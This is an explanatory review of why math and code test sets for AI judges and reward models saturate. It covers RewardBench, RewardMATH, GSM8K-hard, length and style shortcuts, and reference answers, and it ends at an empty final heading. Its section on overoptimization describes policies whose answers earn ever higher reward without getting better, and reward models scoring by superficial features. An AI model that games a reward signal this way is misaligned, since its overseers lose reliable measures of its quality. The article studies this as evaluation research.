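# Why test sets for judging math and code answers saturate, and what this does to rankings of AI judges

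## How an AI judge is tested on pairs of answers

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. Usually it reads a question with two answers and picks the better one; sometimes it reads a single answer and decides whether it is correct. Researchers test a judge on pairs for which they already know the better answer and count how often it picks that one. Many of these test sets consist of math word problems or programming tasks. Several have become so easy that the leading judges differ by only a handful of pairs, so their ranking may reflect luck, mislabelled items or quirks in how the set was built.

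### What judges are for

The most visible use of AI judges is evaluation. A developer with two versions of a chatbot gives both the same questions and counts how often the judge prefers each one's answer, which costs far less than paying people to read everything. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of those from before 2023 used judges, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which covers papers on long-form text, found that half of the papers in a hand-read sample used judges.

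Judges are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After training, a system can generate many candidate answers to one question and let a judge choose among them, though a weak judge can pass over the good ones. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists this use alongside the other two.

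Any language model can act as a judge, but prices vary widely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of grading 1,000 answers to medical questions at $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B, though Opus also graded more carefully, one criterion at a time. Plesner and colleagues measured how well each judge matched a panel of frontier models, then trained small models on the judges' scores. GPT oss 20B matched the panel better than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained on its scores reached a final score of 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok. Training with a very poor judge left the smallest model worse than before. Agreement with a reference seems more useful for identifying bad judges than for ranking good ones, even before a test set gets too easy.

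Some judges are reward models. A reward model gives a single answer a number for its quality and never compares two texts directly. To build one, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, explain, developers copy a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number *r*, and train it on pairs in which someone has marked a preference. A standard formula turns the numbers for two answers into a probability that the first is the preferred one:

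P(first preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Training adjusts the model until the preferred answers get high probabilities. The formula depends only on the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₂, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. On a test pair, the reward model picks the answer with the higher score.

### One pair, and how to score it

Here is an invented grade-school item. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 9. How many bags does she fill? The first answer calculates 6 × 12 = 72, 72 − 45 = 27, and 27 ÷ 9 = 3, and gives 3 bags. The second leaves out the rolls she sold, so it calculates 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 ÷ 9 = 8, and gives 8 bags. A label, hidden from the judge, marks the first answer as better.

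Each item in a pairwise set consists of a problem, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. The marked answer is called the chosen answer, and the other is the rejected answer. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the chosen answer. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is ordinary accuracy on a two-way choice, so a judge that guesses gets about 50%. Some researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1.

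However, the 50% expected from random guessing depends on the scoring rule. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first (or second), so Tan and colleagues ran every pair twice with the order swapped and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%. A judge that guesses at random each time must be right twice, so it scores 25% on average. Tan and colleagues still treat 50% as the random baseline, which makes some judges in their tables look worse than chance when they are only inconsistent.

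### Why so many sets use math and code

A pairwise set needs reliable labels, which are hard to get for most kinds of writing. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on several older sets of human preferences peaks between 60% and 70% because the labellers disagreed with one another. Questions with a definite answer give better labels, but grading them by hand still takes a lot of work. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had three analysts grade each of 1,200 answers to math, reasoning and finance questions using a written solution. All three analysts agreed on only 54% of the items, and the team discarded 13% as ambiguous.

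A program can check math and code answers without relying on anyone's taste. For a word problem, it compares the final number with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs the submitted code on unit tests, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs.

Tan and colleagues generalized this method. They take any set of problems with an answer key or a checker, have one strong model answer each problem several times, and grade the answers automatically. They discard problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of the rest. The method works on thousands of problems with almost no human labor. Because the same model wrote both answers, writing style reveals little about which one is correct.

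People often don't need an AI judge for math and code problems, because a program can check the answers. Plesner and colleagues describe math and code as the areas where training can rely on deterministic checks. The test sets still matter because people also use judges where no checker exists. Users ask for code without supplying unit tests, and for explanations in which the reasoning counts as much as the final number. Researchers use the checkable problems as a sample and hope that the results carry over to problems without a checker.

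### Ceiling, headroom, saturation and stagnation

Answer keys contain mistakes too. Findeis and colleagues built a set of 116 pairs from GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, and checked them all, comparing them with published error lists and solving the rest by hand. Two labels marked the wrong answer as better. A perfect judge would agree with 114 of the 116 labels, or 98.3%. This is the set's ceiling, the highest agreement a judge could reach by being right every time. A judge that scored 100% would have picked two wrong answers. Such label errors can also change the order of the judges, which is a separate problem from the lower maximum.

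Headroom is the number of pairs that a judge still gets wrong but could in principle get right. Findeis and colleagues tested a simple judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on the coding pairs in RewardBench, the test set by Lambert and colleagues, and found more than 97% agreement in every programming language. Each language has 164 pairs, so a better judge could improve on at most five of them.

A test set is saturated when the top judges' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows. This definition comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied 60 language model benchmarks and, using its own index, found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. If the top scores are indistinguishable but well below the highest possible, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may start separating models again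 once someone builds a better one, but a saturated benchmark has little room left for higher scores.

Five reward models that Tan and colleagues ran on JudgeBench show what stagnation looks like. Their agreement on its 350 pairs ranged from 59.4% to 64.3%. Two equally good judges with unrelated errors could easily end up 7 points apart on a set of that size, so the order of the five means little. The ceiling was nowhere near, since o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 80.9% on the same pairs. Newer judges have gone further: *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists 93.5% as the first of two JudgeBench figures for the model Kimi-K3. (No whole number of correct verdicts out of 350 rounds to 93.5%, so this figure probably comes from a part of the set.)

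Telling the two conditions apart requires knowing the ceiling, which is unknown for most benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a substitute and concede that this blurs the distinction. The distinction blurs because the leading models are then close to the substitute ceiling by definition, even if they score badly. The real ceiling is easier to find for math and code sets, because a patient person can check the labels and calculate it, as Findeis and colleagues did.

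### A simple model of a judge

A small calculation helps in reading agreement scores. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies cited. Suppose a judge works out each problem for itself. With probability *s* it finds the right solution, and then it picks the answer that matches. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. Its expected agreement is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2

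If two judges solve 90% and 97% of the problems, the formula gives 95% and 98.5% agreement, so a 7-point gap in solving ability shrinks to 3.5 points on the test. On a set of 200 pairs, the weaker judge makes about 10 errors and the stronger one about 3. The gap halves at every level of difficulty because each judge guesses correctly on about half the problems it fails to solve. An easy set also leaves very few failures to compare.

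The simple model's central assumption, that judging depends on being able to solve the problem, has decent support. Krumdick and colleagues split their pairs by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The simple model predicts a kappa of 1 on the questions it got right and 0 on the others. When GPT-4o was given its own earlier answer as a reference, its kappa was 0.78 on the first group and 0.14 on the second, which is within the margin of error of guessing. Without any reference, the contrast was much weaker, 0.51 against 0.28. A model that can solve a problem apparently does not always do so when asked only to compare two answers.

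Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, are more sceptical that being able to solve a question helps a model judge answers to it. They had eleven models grade single answers as correct or incorrect, and all eleven did better on questions they could solve, including on GSM8K. But much of that difference arose because the judges tended to call answers correct, and other models' answers usually are correct on questions that a judge finds easy. Across individual questions, solving and judging were only weakly correlated. Judges' leniency is less of a problem with pairs, because exactly one answer in each pair is right and a general tendency to call answers correct favours neither.

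The assumption that a judge guesses when it cannot solve a problem has less support. Tan and colleagues had several models both solve the JudgeBench problems and judge the pairs. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems, so the formula predicts 77% agreement, or 66% after allowing for the rule that a verdict must stay the same when the two answers are swapped. It judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell 9 points short of its adjusted prediction. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75% of the pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems, while in coding it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%.

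One likely reason is that a judge that fails to solve a problem often picks the answer that matches its own wrong result instead of guessing. If it overlooks the 45 rolls sold in the baker's problem and arrives at 8 bags, it will confidently pick the rejected answer, whereas a coin flip would be right half the time. The risk is greatest when the judge itself wrote the rejected answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 64.3% agreement on JudgeBench pairs written by GPT-4o, but only 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers. The second set was somewhat harder for GPT-4o too, but GPT-4o lost less than 3 points on it. On hard programming problems, Findeis and colleagues found that ordinary judges picked the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. GPT-4 wrote all the incorrect programs, and the team suspects that judges favor code that resembles their own.

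A judge can also do better than guessing without solving anything if the pairs contain a shortcut, meaning a feature that gives away the label. In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps than the incorrect ones, according to a criticism made in work on RewardMATH, a competing set, and reported by Findeis and colleagues. A judge that prefers shorter solutions would do well on those pairs. Tan and colleagues found a subtler case. Their automatic checker rejected some correct solutions because of their formatting, so a judge could have earned credit on those pairs by preferring the tidier answer. Tan and colleagues had a second model check the solutions and removed those where it disagreed with the checker.

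The formula can account for both complications if we replace the coin flip with a probability *q*, the judge's chance of picking the chosen answer on a problem it cannot solve. Agreement is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*. Shared mistakes push *q* below one half, and shortcuts push it above. A judge that solves 90% of the problems but is right on only 20% of the rest reaches 92% agreement. A judge that solves only 80%, but has a shortcut that works on 90% of the rest, reaches 98% and ranks higher.

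## RewardBench: code and math pairs that judges nearly solved

Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released RewardBench in March 2024, and it soon became the standard test set for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs: 358 on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. The reasoning section, nearly half of the total, is all code and math, and its best score passed 97% within months. High scores on the code pairs mostly reflect skill at finding bugs, but a judge could do nearly as well on the math pairs by noticing which answer a person had written.

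### The code pairs

The code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, a set of short programming problems, each with a working and a buggy solution. Lambert and colleagues made the working solution the chosen answer and the buggy one the rejected answer. They note that the two often differ by only one or two tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads. In an invented example, a function that should count the values up to and including a limit uses "<" instead of "<=". Two such programs have the same length, layout and variable names, so a judge can't use style to tell which is correct. It has to work out what the code does, or at least recognise what normally belongs in that spot.

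HumanEvalPack has 164 problems, and each appears in six languages: Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C++ and Rust. That makes 984 pairs, but they are not 984 separate pieces of evidence. A judge that misunderstands a problem in Java will probably misunderstand it in Go too. A standard formula for clustered samples gives the equivalent number of independent pairs:

984 / (1 + 5ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between a judge's errors on different versions of the same problem. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the set is worth all 984 pairs. If a judge that fails a problem in one language always fails it in all six, ρ is 1 and the set is worth 164 pairs. An illustrative ρ of 0.3 gives 394 pairs. For a judge with 97% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points with 984 independent pairs and 2.6 points with 164, so a one-point lead on the code pairs means little even if ρ is 0.

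### The math pairs

The 447 math pairs use problems from MATH500, a widely used test set of 500 high school problems. The chosen answer is the human-written reference solution. The rejected answer comes from PRM800K, a dataset in which people graded a model's solutions step by step. The model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences. Lambert and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had made an error, so that no pair would contain two correct answers.

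One problem is to find the smallest positive integer *k* that makes 240*k* a perfect cube. Since 240 = 2⁴ × 3 × 5, and every exponent in a cube must be a multiple of 3, the smallest *k* is 2² × 3² × 5² = 900. The human solution is two lines long. The GPT-4 solution has eight numbered steps in a chatty first person ("I already have 2³, which is good"). It drops a factor of 2 and ends with the wrong answer, 225. After seeing a few such pairs, someone who knew no mathematics could learn to pick out the human solution by its style.

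Some of the labels may also be wrong. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2024 critique of the math pairs, cites a finding that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are incorrect. Those annotations grade single steps, while a pair's label depends on the whole answer, so the 20% figure doesn't apply directly to RewardBench's labels. But a high score on these pairs can't rule out label errors, because a judge that always preferred the terse human solution would agree with the label even if GPT-4's solution were correct.

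### How the two halves combine

There are more than twice as many code pairs as math pairs. Lambert and colleagues wanted the two skills to count equally, so they gave the math pairs extra weight:

reasoning score = ½ × (agreement on math) + ½ × (agreement on code)

The reasoning score weights math and code equally, so each of the 447 math pairs affects it as much as 2.2 of the 984 code pairs. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 98.7% on math and averaged 96.0% on code, for a reasoning score of 97.3%.

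Giving math and code equal weight matters when a judge is much better at one than the other. In mid-2024, GPT-4 Turbo missed only one of the 164 Python pairs and averaged 98% across the six languages, but it scored 67.3% on math. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on math and 60% on code. Their reasoning scores were 82.7% and 77.5%, only 5 points apart. Counting every pair equally would have given about 88% and 71%. Equal weight for math and code was a sensible way to combine two skills, but it also magnified the effect of whatever the small model was exploiting in the math pairs.

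### The climb to the ceiling

In the results Lambert and colleagues published in mid-2024, scores on RewardBench's reasoning section ranged from about 35% to 97%, with models at nearly every level in between. This spread made the section look like one of the more informative parts of the benchmark, but the top scores were already bunched near 100%. ArmoRM scored 97.3%, with 6 errors on the math pairs and 39 on the code pairs. Rust was its weakest language, with 13 errors out of 164.

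In December 2024, *AceMath*, a paper on training models for mathematics, described accuracy on the math pairs as saturated, at more than 95%. In May 2025, Kim, Kang and colleagues published scores for 14 reward models on the same pairs. ArmoRM was still first at 98.7%. Skywork-Reward, a newer model of the same size, scored 97.8%, a difference of four pairs.

General-purpose language models caught up without special training for the task. GPT-4o reached the 97% on the code pairs mentioned earlier with only a plain prompt, and Findeis and colleagues (July 2025) found that the model, by then more than a year old, also exceeded 90% on math. Lambert's team had measured only 72.5% on math for the first version of GPT-4o, so the prompt or the later version apparently made a large difference. Much stronger models have come out since, so the code pairs can hardly separate the best judges now. The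 successor set, *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses new prompts, and scores on it are about 20 points lower.

### The shortcut in the math pairs

The correct math solutions have fewer steps because people wrote them. People skip steps and do arithmetic in their heads, while language models write everything out. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) made this their main criticism of the math pairs, since a judge can use the number of steps as a shortcut. The same group's 2025 study found that human solutions to these problems average 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407.

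The gap was partly deliberate. Many reward models favour long answers regardless of quality, so Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench with chosen answers that are shorter than the rejected ones or about the same length. This penalises a preference for long answers, but it also rewards a preference for short ones. Lambert and colleagues warned that the format of the reasoning pairs might contain spurious correlations of this kind.

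RewardBench's table of results already contained signs of trouble. A reward model called Beaver-7b-v1.0 picked the correct math solution only 8.7% of the time. Random guessing would get about 50%, so Beaver must have preferred some feature, presumably length or detail, that distinguishes the incorrect solution from the correct one in nearly every pair. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a very small model, got 86.4%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got 61.1%. It is hard to believe that the small model was better at math.

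### RewardMATH

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called RewardMATH, with 483 problems also taken from MATH500. It replaces each human solution with a step-by-step version that GPT-4 wrote from it, so the correct answer looks like the work of a language model. It also compares each correct answer with nine incorrect ones, written by a variety of models.

A judge gets credit for a problem only if it scores the correct answer above all nine others, so random guessing would score about 10%. Because this rule is strict, the researchers also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives full credit when the correct answer ranks first, half when it ranks second, a third when it ranks third, and so on.

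According to *AceMath*, most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH, compared with more than 95% on the old pairs. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most ordinary language models scored near zero when they rated one answer at a time, with the GPT-4 family as the exception. These near-zero scores come partly from the scoring rule, because many of the models gave right and wrong answers the same rating and a tie counts as a failure. A judge with a coarse scale can rarely place one answer strictly above nine others, even if it would do better when comparing two answers side by side.

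The order of the models also changed. OpenAssistant's small reward model, near the top on the old pairs, fell below Beaver-7b-v2.0, which had been last. InternLM2-7B ranked first among the reward models that give each answer a single overall score.

To check whether the harder test was also a better one, Kim and colleagues compared its scores with results from best-of-n sampling. In this method, a language model, called the policy, writes many answers to each math problem, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The researchers counted how many of the picks were correct. The RewardMATH scores and these results had an r² above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For scores on the old pairs, r² was below 0.13.

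### Removing the shortcut and adding rivals

RewardMATH changed the style of the answers and the number of competing answers at once, so we can't tell which change caused its results. To separate these effects, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, scored 14 reward models on 16 versions of the test, all built on MATH500. They varied the source of the correct answers, the source of the incorrect ones, and the number of each.

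As a yardstick, they used overoptimization, which happens when a policy's answers get higher and higher rewards without getting any better. For each reward model, they had a policy write 1,024 answers to every problem and let the reward model pick its favourite from larger and larger groups of *n* answers. As *n* grows, the selection pressure grows too. The usual measure of that pressure is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which reaches 5.93 at 1,024 answers. The researchers fitted one curve to the actual accuracy of the picks, *f*, and another to the reward model's own scores, *g*, with the square root of the pressure as *x*. They then calculated

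γ = ∫ |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| d*x* / ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*

A γ of 0 means reward and accuracy move together. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so a test that predicted γ and needed less compute would be useful.

The table shows scores for three of the 14 reward models on six versions of the test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. The last column shows the r² between test scores and γ across all 14, with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy.

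| Correct answer | Incorrect answers | ArmoRM | OpenAssistant 1.4B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4's, as in RewardBench | 98.7 | 95.1 | 66.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-4's, as in RewardBench | 87.8 | 20.2 | 65.2 | 0.18 |
| Human solution | One, from varied models | 73.4 | 79.5 | 88.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One, from varied models | 67.5 | 50.6 | 88.9 | 0.82 |
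| GPT-4o rewrite | Three, from varied models | 40.2 | 21.4 | 74.4 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine, from varied models | 20.5 | 7.0 | 59.4 | 0.94 |

The shortcut is clearest in the OpenAssistant model, whose score fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when the correct solutions were rewritten in a longer form, even though the same answers were still right. When each correct solution was compared with a single wrong answer, drawn from varied models, the model did no better than chance.

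Rewriting the correct answers doesn't remove every stylistic clue, because the old wrong answers also have a recognisable style. GRM-Gemma-2B, another small reward model, scored 98.4% when the rewritten solutions were paired with those answers, but 42.8% when each was paired with one wrong answer from varied models. It had evidently learned to give low scores to that version of GPT-4's writing. This also explains why neither change raises r² much by itself. Changing only the correct answers raises it to 0.18 and changing only the incorrect ones to 0.25, while changing both raises it to 0.82.

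ArmoRM's score fell by 78 points between the first and last rows of the table. The new answers account for 31 of those points, and the move from one wrong answer per problem to nine accounts for the other 47. Most of the second drop comes from requiring the judge to beat all nine wrong answers instead of one. A judge that beat each wrong answer 67.5% of the time, independently, would beat all nine on only 0.675⁹, or 3%, of the problems. ArmoRM managed 20.5% because its errors cluster on the hard problems. The fall from 98.7% to 20.5% therefore makes the old score look more inflated than it was. It is fairer to compare 98.7% with 67.5%, since both scores come from single pairs and have the same 50% baseline.

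Removing the shortcut did most to make the test informative, while adding rivals did most to lower the scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, r² rose from 0.01 on the old pairs to 0.60 with both repairs and 0.80 with nine rivals, so the rivals seem to add something. This makes sense for best-of-n sampling, where a single wrong answer gets picked if its reward is high enough. Fourteen reward models are enough to show that the old pairs have almost no predictive value, but too few to settle how much the rivals add.

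γ and all these test versions use the same 500 problems, but the pattern also holds on problems from outside the test. Kim and colleagues had the reward models choose among 64 answers to each of 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, a rough calculation from their listed scores gives an r² between test scores and exam results of about 0.05 for the old pairs, 0.67 for single pairs with both repairs, and 0.83 with nine rivals.

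The evidence from training is weaker. The researchers used ten of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the MATH500 problems, a range not much wider than the margin of error on 500 problems. Best-of-64 results on the same problems ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%. The test versions that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting the PPO results. One had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached more than 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on steady, graded rewards than on getting the top-ranked answer right, and they advise against designing a test only to predict γ.

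### Rewording the questions and answers

RewardMATH replaced the answers, whereas *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) kept RewardBench's pairs and changed the wording. Its edits, which include typos and paraphrases, are meant to preserve the meaning of the text or at least the ranking of the two answers. A third group of edits, described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), targets code, math and safety pairs, where quirks of the original data might influence a reward model.

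A judge that checks whether a solution is correct should give the same verdict after a harmless change of wording. Wu and colleagues found that the leading reward models often didn't. Even minor edits substantially reduced their accuracy, sometimes to significantly below chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that progress on standard test sets may partly reflect overfitting, meaning that models have adapted to features of the test data that don't carry over to other text.

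The scores below chance are the most informative, because edits that only confused a reward model should have moved its agreement towards 50%. To score lower than that, the model must be responding to some feature that now favors the wrong answer. This fits the math pairs well, where Beaver and the OpenAssistant model both fell far below 50% when length favored the wrong answer.

The drop might instead reflect a general weakness, since a reward model could be equally fragile on text unrelated to RewardBench. Applying the same edits to newly written pairs would help separate this explanation from overfitting, because a much smaller drop there would point to overfitting. The edits are also imperfect. *reWordBench* (2025) acknowledges in its limitations section that language models wrote some of the paraphrases and that the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. A careless paraphrase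 of a math problem can change its answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores. On RewardBench's harder chat pairs, this cut the drop in performance from rewording roughly in half, and it helped with kinds of edits the training had not covered. When they used these reward models to improve a language model's answers, the answers won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced with an ordinary reward model. Some of the fragility therefore comes from training, and developers can reduce it.

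### What the high scores do show

A score of 97% on the code pairs is evidence of a real skill. The two programs in each pair are nearly identical, so a judge can't rely on length or style and has to find the bug. Strong general models score this high in all six languages, while the OpenAssistant model, which did well on math, scores close to chance. But the skill is narrow, because the functions are short, the problems have been public for years, and a judge that remembers the usual solution only needs to spot the symbol that doesn't belong. On the harder programming problems mentioned earlier, ordinary judges did worse than chance.

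In Lambert and colleagues' table, an older OpenAssistant reward model scored 100% on the Python pairs and 0.6% on the C++ versions of the same problems. No plausible level of programming skill explains both scores, so the cause is probably an artefact of formatting or scoring. Without results for the other five languages, the perfect Python score would have looked impressive.

High scores on the math pairs show much less. Of the three reward models in the table, the two that scored above 95% on the old pairs were the worst at choosing among 64 answers to each MATH500 problem. ArmoRM's picks were correct 37.8% of the time and the OpenAssistant model's 26.2%, against 52.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had scored only 66.4% on the old pairs. So a low score doesn't prove poor mathematical judgment either. Process reward models may do worse on human solutions that leave out the steps they are meant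 to score.

Even with clean pairs, agreement would not fully measure a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a reward model because it leads by a point or two, but it matters less to someone who only wants a judge to compare two finished answers.

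Kim and colleagues also tried their repairs on code. For each HumanEvalPack problem, they collected three correct and three incorrect programs from a pool of five language models, then scored nine reward models by averaging over all the comparisons between correct and incorrect programs. They then had each reward model choose among 16 candidate programs for problems in MBPP+, another set of programming tasks. The new scores tracked the reward models' results on MBPP+ better than RewardBench's scores did. A reward model choosing among 16 independently written programs rarely has to compare two that differ by a single symbol.

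## GSM8K: grade-school math pairs before and after filtering for difficulty

Kim and colleagues made RewardBench's math pairs harder by changing the answers, while Findeis and colleagues selected harder problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that strong models almost always solve. Findeis and colleagues kept only the problems that GPT-4o got wrong. On the pairs they built from these problems, agreement was around 56%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. But filtering by one model's failures ties the set to that model's weaknesses and tends to select flawed questions.

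### From under half to nearly all

OpenAI researchers released GSM8K in 2021, with about 8,500 problems, of which 1,319 form the test split. Freelancers hired through Upwork wrote the early problems and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped produce the rest, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

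When GSM8K came out, the best models solved fewer than half of its problems, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025). By June 2024, developers were reporting more than 95% for their top models. In November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, of the research group Epoch AI, described the leading models' scores as near-perfect. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested the three models of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) and found only 35 problems, or 2.7% of the test split, that all three failed.

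Pairs built from all of GSM8K would therefore do little to separate good judges. Under the solve-or-guess model, the scores of judges that solve 95% and 97% of the problems would differ by only about 13 pairs out of 1,319. The pairs are also hard to build, because each one needs a wrong answer and strong models rarely produce one.

### Judging follows solving, with some help

How much a judge's ability to solve a problem helps it grade answers depends on the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers to ten math questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chatbot questions introduced in the paper. GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases with a plain prompt and 6 when the prompt told it to work out the problem before grading. It misjudged 3 when it solved the problem separately, before seeing the two answers,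 and then received its own solution as a reference.

The last two prompts differ in whether GPT-4 is given the two answers while it solves the problem. When it was, it often copied their mistakes into its own solution. With only twenty cases, the difference between 6 errors and 3 could be chance, but the drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be.

A judge's own solution helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers that come with MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0, and concluded that the points lie on a line.

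Krumdick and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing judges given no reference, their own answer as a reference, or a reference written by a person. The table uses figures from the April 2026 revision of their study. It shows Cohen's kappa on pairs of answers, split by whether the judge could answer the question itself.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer | Solved, human answer | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer | Failed, human answer |
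|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's figure without a reference was 0.51 in the first version of the study and is now 0.78, so the gap between solved and failed questions is now wide even when the judge has no reference.

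On the questions GPT-4o failed, its kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it was given a correct human reference answer. This suggests that its low kappa came from lacking the correct result, not from the questions being harder for any judge. Giving it its own wrong answer as the reference didn't help and probably hurt.

The quality of the reference can matter more than the quality of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the human graders more often when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. But GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written references if someone had checked that they were correct. Wrong references led judges to reject correct answers.

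### The pairs that GPT-4o failed

Findeis and colleagues needed math pairs that good judges didn't already get right. They selected 116 GSM8K problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve and paired each official solution with GPT-4o's wrong one. They call the result GSM8k hard.

In one of the problems, Carlos plants a lemon tree for $90. Each year it grows 7 lemons, which he sells for $1.50 each, and it costs $3 a year to water and feed. The question is how many years it will take before he starts earning money on the tree. In both GPT-4o's solution and the official one, he makes $10.50 − $3 = $7.50 a year and needs 90 ÷ 7.5 = 12 years to recover the cost. GPT-4o answers 12, but the official answer is 13 because he doesn't make money until the year after he recovers the cost.

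A judge can get all the arithmetic right here and still pick the wrong solution, because the two differ only in their interpretation of the question.

Findeis and colleagues tried four ordinary judges. Two were simply asked to pick the better text, one using GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4o. The other two were widely used setups. AlpacaEval 2.0 ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and ArenaHard, which has the judge write its own answer first, ran on GPT-4o. The team also combined the judges with an agent that could run code to check the math. This helped some of them, but agreement stayed around 56%, and ArenaHard alone beat every version with the agent.

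With 116 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a score of 56% is about 9 points, so a judge with that score can't be distinguished from one that guesses at random. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had failed, with its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.16, which corresponds to about 58% agreement.

The same judges did much better on harder mathematics. Findeis and colleagues tested them on RewardMATH, pairing each correct solution with one randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4o scored 75% with the bare prompt and 88% with the ArenaHard prompt, and the agent raised both scores to about 93%. RewardMATH uses high school problems, many of them much harder than GSM8K's, but nobody had removed the ones that GPT-4o could solve.

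Running code helped less on the GSM8K pairs than one might expect. The agent did use its tools, falling back on the ordinary judge for only 0.3% of the pairs. Giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the agent's step-by-step guidance didn't improve the results. A likely reason is that the mistakes left after filtering are often misreadings, as in the lemon tree problem. Running code can confirm that 90 ÷ 7.5 is 12, but not whether Carlos has to wait 12 years or 13.

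### How filtering brings agreement down to chance

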